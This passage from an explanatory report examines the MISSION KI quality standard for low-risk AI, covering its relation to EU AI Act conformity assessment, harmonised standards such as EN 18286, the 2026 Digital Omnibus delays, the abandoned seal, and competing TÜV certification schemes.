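The third pillar had two main programmes. The AI Founder Fellowship helped doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers turn their research into companies. The 2025 schedule ran from a kick-off in February to an investor pitch in October, with three training camps on business models, customers, and launch and fundraising. Fellows could also get mentoring and up to €15,000 for IT services and computing power. In the matching programme, MISSION KI staff worked out where a mid-sized firm could use AI, looked for suitable start-ups, arranged one-to-one meetings and supported the first steps of any cooperation that followed. The first matching event, in Heilbronn in July 2024, brought together firms from Baden-Württemberg and start-ups from all over Germany. The project scheduled two more, in Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia, for May and June 2025. Boffen said the Heilbronn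 event had already led to "fruitful collaborations", but he gave no figures.

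## What is an assessment worth under the EU AI Act and in the market?

A pass under the MISSION KI quality standard has no formal effect under the AI Act. It cannot show that a high-risk system is lawful, and low-risk systems don't need such proof. If a low-risk system later becomes high-risk, the tests and documents behind the pass may save work. In the market, the value of a pass depends on how much customers trust a report that the supplier usually writes itself, and there is little sign so far that customers ask for one.

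### How high-risk systems prove conformity

Before a company can sell a high-risk system in the EU, it must complete a conformity assessment. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control. It checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

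Other systems may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments. Providers of biometric systems must use one unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. AI in a product such as a medical device goes through the assessment that the law on that product requires, which often involves a notified body too.

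The Act therefore lets many providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, much as MISSION KI does. Under the Act, though, a provider that signs the declaration takes legal responsibility for it, must keep the documentation for ten years and risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if the assessment is wrong. No authority enforces the MISSION KI standard, so a company that grades itself too generously mainly risks its reputation, unless its advertising misleads customers in breach of other laws.

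Harmonised standards make the provider's task easier. According to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission requests a standard, one of the three recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) develops it, and the Commission reviews the result. If the review is positive, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow it then gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but then they have to work out for themselves how to satisfy the law.

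The MISSION KI standard did not go through this process, and it applies to systems outside the high-risk requirements anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains that guides by independent authors or industry alliances give no presumption of conformity, although they may appear earlier or suit a particular situation better. MISSION KI's standard appeared about eight months before the first European standard written for the Act.

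### Where the standard fits below the threshold

For low-risk AI, the Act's main duties concern transparency. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine, mark AI-generated content in certain cases, and disclose deepfakes. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

Under Article 95, the EU's AI Office and the member states must encourage voluntary codes of conduct through which companies apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that aren't high-risk. A code may also cover the EU's ethics guidelines, energy use or inclusive design, with clear objectives and indicators to measure progress. Companies can write codes themselves or through their associations.

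The MISSION KI standard fits most naturally into the Act as part of an Article 95 code of conduct. A trade association could adopt a code under which its members assess their products with the standard and publish the reports. The code could also set a target for energy use, which the standard does not cover. However, acatech describes the standard only as compatible with the Act, not as an Article 95 code, and including it in one would not create a presumption of conformity.

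### What carries over to a high-risk system

The standard's dimensions resemble the high-risk requirements in Articles 9 to 15 because, as acatech points out, the expert group's ethics guidelines were a foundation for both. The table sets the Act's requirements beside the closest parts of the standard.

| AI Act requirement | Closest part of the MISSION KI standard | What a provider would probably have to add |
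|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risk management | Protection needs analysis | A continuous process that covers foreseeable misuse and risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Article 10: data governance | Data quality and integrity; avoidance of unjustified bias | Evidence on the Act's specific criteria for training, validation and test data |
| Article 11: technical documentation | Use case description; documentation; final report | The full contents that the Act prescribes, with a simpler form for smaller firms |
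| Article 12: record-keeping | Traceability and documentation | Automatic logging throughout the system's life |
| Article 13: information for deployers | Explainability; external communication | Instructions that give the system's accuracy, limits and known risks |
| Article 14: human oversight | Human capacity to act; human supervision | Measures against people trusting the output too readily |
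| Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Performance and robustness; fallback plans; resistance to attacks | Declared accuracy figures and the metrics behind them |

Individual observables may already cover some of the items in the last column. The largest gap is in Article 9. A protection needs analysis covers the consequences of a system failing to work as intended, but the Act also requires the provider to consider foreseeable misuse. A company using the MISSION KI standard can also leave out whole dimensions that do not matter for its product. Under the Act, a provider of a high-risk system can adapt its measures to the intended purpose, but it has no general option to drop a requirement.

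Outside Articles 9 to 15, the provider must also have a quality management system under Article 17, monitor the product's performance after sale, and report serious incidents. MISSION KI assesses one version of one product, so a pass gives little evidence about how the company is run. Conversely, the standard's criteria on proprietary data and stakeholder participation have no direct counterpart in Articles 9 to 15.

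Suppose the furniture shop from the earlier example did let its chatbot judge customers' creditworthiness. It could reuse some of its documents, its method for testing the chatbot with misspelt questions, and its protections against people extracting other customers' data. But it would have to produce most of its results again. Its figures on return deadlines, for example, don't measure whether the chatbot wrongly refuses credit to people from certain districts.

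### The law in late 2026

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm Cooley reported in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. Legislators postponed the duties because standards and national arrangements for conformity assessment were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

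The amendments also changed which AI systems count as low-risk. Many systems are high-risk because they are safety components, and the recitals now explain that this term excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation. Acatech's example of a system that optimises electricity distribution therefore fits the standard better than it did in 2025. The Union also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban can apply to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The provider would need to check this before treating the product as low-risk.

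Another change could help companies with the standard's criterion on unjustified bias. Checking whether a system treats ethnic groups differently is hard without data on ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases to find and correct bias. The amendments extend this permission to providers and deployers of other systems, where strictly necessary and under the same safeguards.

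Work on the European standards is progressing slowly. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its first standard for the Act, EN 18286, came five years later. It specifies a quality management system for providers and supports Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first parts of a wider set that will cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

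CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. DIN (2026) sells the German edition from €149.80. A company that already expects its product to be high-risk would do better to start with EN 18286 than with MISSION KI. But the standard concerns the organisation rather than the product, so it cannot replace tests of a particular system's accuracy or security.

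Consumer representation in the drafting also differed. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). None of the six organisations in the MISSION KI consortium was a consumer body.

### What happened to the seal

The seal that acatech announced in November 2023 was to follow once the consortium had written a standard for awarding it. VDE expected the seal to give private and industrial users more certainty about systems that had only transparency duties, and to set minimum requirements across the market.

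Two years later the partners presented the first half of that plan. When VDE announced the standard and portal in November 2025, it promised companies "structured proof of quality" in the form of a test report but did not mention a seal. MISSION KI probably never issued one, since neither VDE nor acatech has named a body that awards a seal or a company that holds one. They have not publicly explained what became of the idea.

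The project's timetable may be part of the explanation. A seal needs a permanent owner to decide which products may carry it, investigate complaints and withdraw it from products that no longer qualify. MISSION KI was about to lose its funding when it presented the standard. Self-assessment also made a seal harder, because the owner would have had to endorse grades it had not checked.

Unlike a seal, the report shows a careful buyer which protection needs the supplier rated as high and where the product was weak. But a buyer comparing ten chatbots may not have time to read ten reports.

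### Use since the project ended

It is unclear who maintains the standard. In its release of November 2025, VDE directed companies to the project's website for both the standard and the portal. The software is open source, so volunteers or companies could in principle maintain it. Neither VDE nor acatech has named an organisation responsible for updates after December 2025. Updates matter because, since the amendments of July 2026, a description of the high-risk threshold written in 2025 could lead a company to put its product in the wrong category.

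VDE's advisory service is the clearest sign of continued activity. In February 2026 VDE promised clients greater customer trust, better market prospects and lower liability risks for manufacturers, but gave no figures or customer examples. Records of careful testing can help a company show it was not negligent, but they help much less where the law makes manufacturers liable without fault. A report that records a known weakness might even help the person suing.

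Companies that have publicly reported using the standard are harder to find. The empty list of use cases in the OECD's catalogue is weak evidence of low uptake, because the standard was two months old in January 2026 and the catalogue relies on users to submit examples. Companies can also complete the assessment privately and show the report only to a customer. Still, neither VDE nor acatech has named a company that passed, which is surprising for a standard meant to help companies advertise their products.

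Public purchasing is perhaps the best opportunity for the MISSION KI assessment. VDE says that start-ups can use their results in tenders, but it names no authority that has taken them into account. The European Commission's *Mustervertragsklauseln für die Vergabe öffentlicher Aufträge für KI ohne hohes Risiko* (2025), a working document rather than an official position, provides model contract clauses for buying AI that is not high-risk. These clauses would work well with a MISSION KI report, since a town council would have information from the report before signing and a claim under the contract if the supplier broke its promises.

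### Rival offers

The strongest competition comes from TÜV AI.Lab, which helped write the standard. It developed a joint certification programme for the German TÜV companies. In September 2026 their association, TÜV-Verband, expected certificates to be available from the end of the year (*TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*). By late November it was planning regular operation in 2027 (*TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*). The pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the Baden-Württemberg police and CoPilot Pflege.

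*TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes three certificates that companies can choose independently. AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety in systems outside the high-risk category, so it competes directly with MISSION KI. For AI Risk Coverage, assessors examine documents and visit the provider to see how it limits the risks of a particular use. AI Assurance adds technical tests of selected properties, such as how the system handles unexpected input.

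Individual TÜV companies have their own labels. TÜV Saarland Solutions' *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) sets out public requirements for a tested AI application, including monitoring in operation and structured logs that the provider keeps for an appropriate period. TÜV SÜD can include energy efficiency in its test programmes for low-risk AI. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertises an independent certification called TRUSTIFAI as already available. It is unrelated to DFKI's TrustifAI, the Kaiserslautern part of MISSION KI, but a customer could easily confuse the two.

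The ZERTIFIZIERTE KI ("certified AI") project in North Rhine-Westphalia produced tools rather than a label. Fraunhofer IAIS, another MISSION KI partner, led it with three universities, DIN and the BSI. Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026) reports that the partners built a test platform and prototype tools and tried them with companies from several industries. At the closing event on 7 December 2026, they presented a new edition of the Fraunhofer assessment catalogue, which relates its criteria in detail to the AI Act. People have downloaded the catalogue more than 7,000 times since 2021. The new edition may be a better but more demanding guide than MISSION KI for a company unsure whether its product will stay below the high-risk threshold.

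### Criticism and replies

With so many labels, buyers may struggle to tell what each one means. In 2023 VDE wanted common criteria to create comparable market conditions, but this only works if many suppliers use them. Hesse argues that the TÜV programme needs separate certificates because the risks differ between uses, but adds that a certificate must make clear what the assessors checked. MISSION KI does this fairly well through its report, but it has not become the common reference its founders hoped for.

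Self-grading is more of a problem commercially than legally. Hesse reports a representative survey of 1,009 people aged 16 and over, conducted by the polling institute forsa for the TÜV association. Asked whom they trusted most to check the safety of AI, 55% chose independent testing organisations and 6% chose manufacturers. Voluntary certificates and seals from independent bodies were important to 73%. The association's members sell such certificates, and the survey covered members of the public rather than purchasing managers. Even so, the gap suggests that a supplier's own report will not persuade many consumers. Acatech responds that companies can have their results validated externally, but a company that pays for this may prefer to pay a little more for a certificate with a familiar name.

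This also complicates the objection that the partners profit from the standard. VDE earns money when companies need help with it. TÜV AI.Lab's owners may earn more if companies choose a TÜV certificate instead, which gives them little reason to promote a free self-assessment. Neglect by the partners may be as much of a risk to MISSION KI as self-interested promotion.

An assessment with 15 criteria is also a lot of work for small firms, given that EU legislators softened the duty to train staff in AI partly because it burdened smaller enterprises. The standard is voluntary, and its protection needs analysis removes irrelevant work, but firms can skip the assessment only while customers do not insist on a report. If public authorities began to require one in tenders, which VDE would presumably welcome, small suppliers would have to do the work or lose the contract.

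We can still only guess how much work that would be. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, to examine how companies are dealing with the Act's technical standards. No comparable study of the MISSION KI standard has appeared. The public accounts of its benefits come from acatech, VDE and their partners. An independent evaluation could start by recording how many hours each assessment takes at a few small firms and asking the firms' customers whether the report affected their decision to buy.
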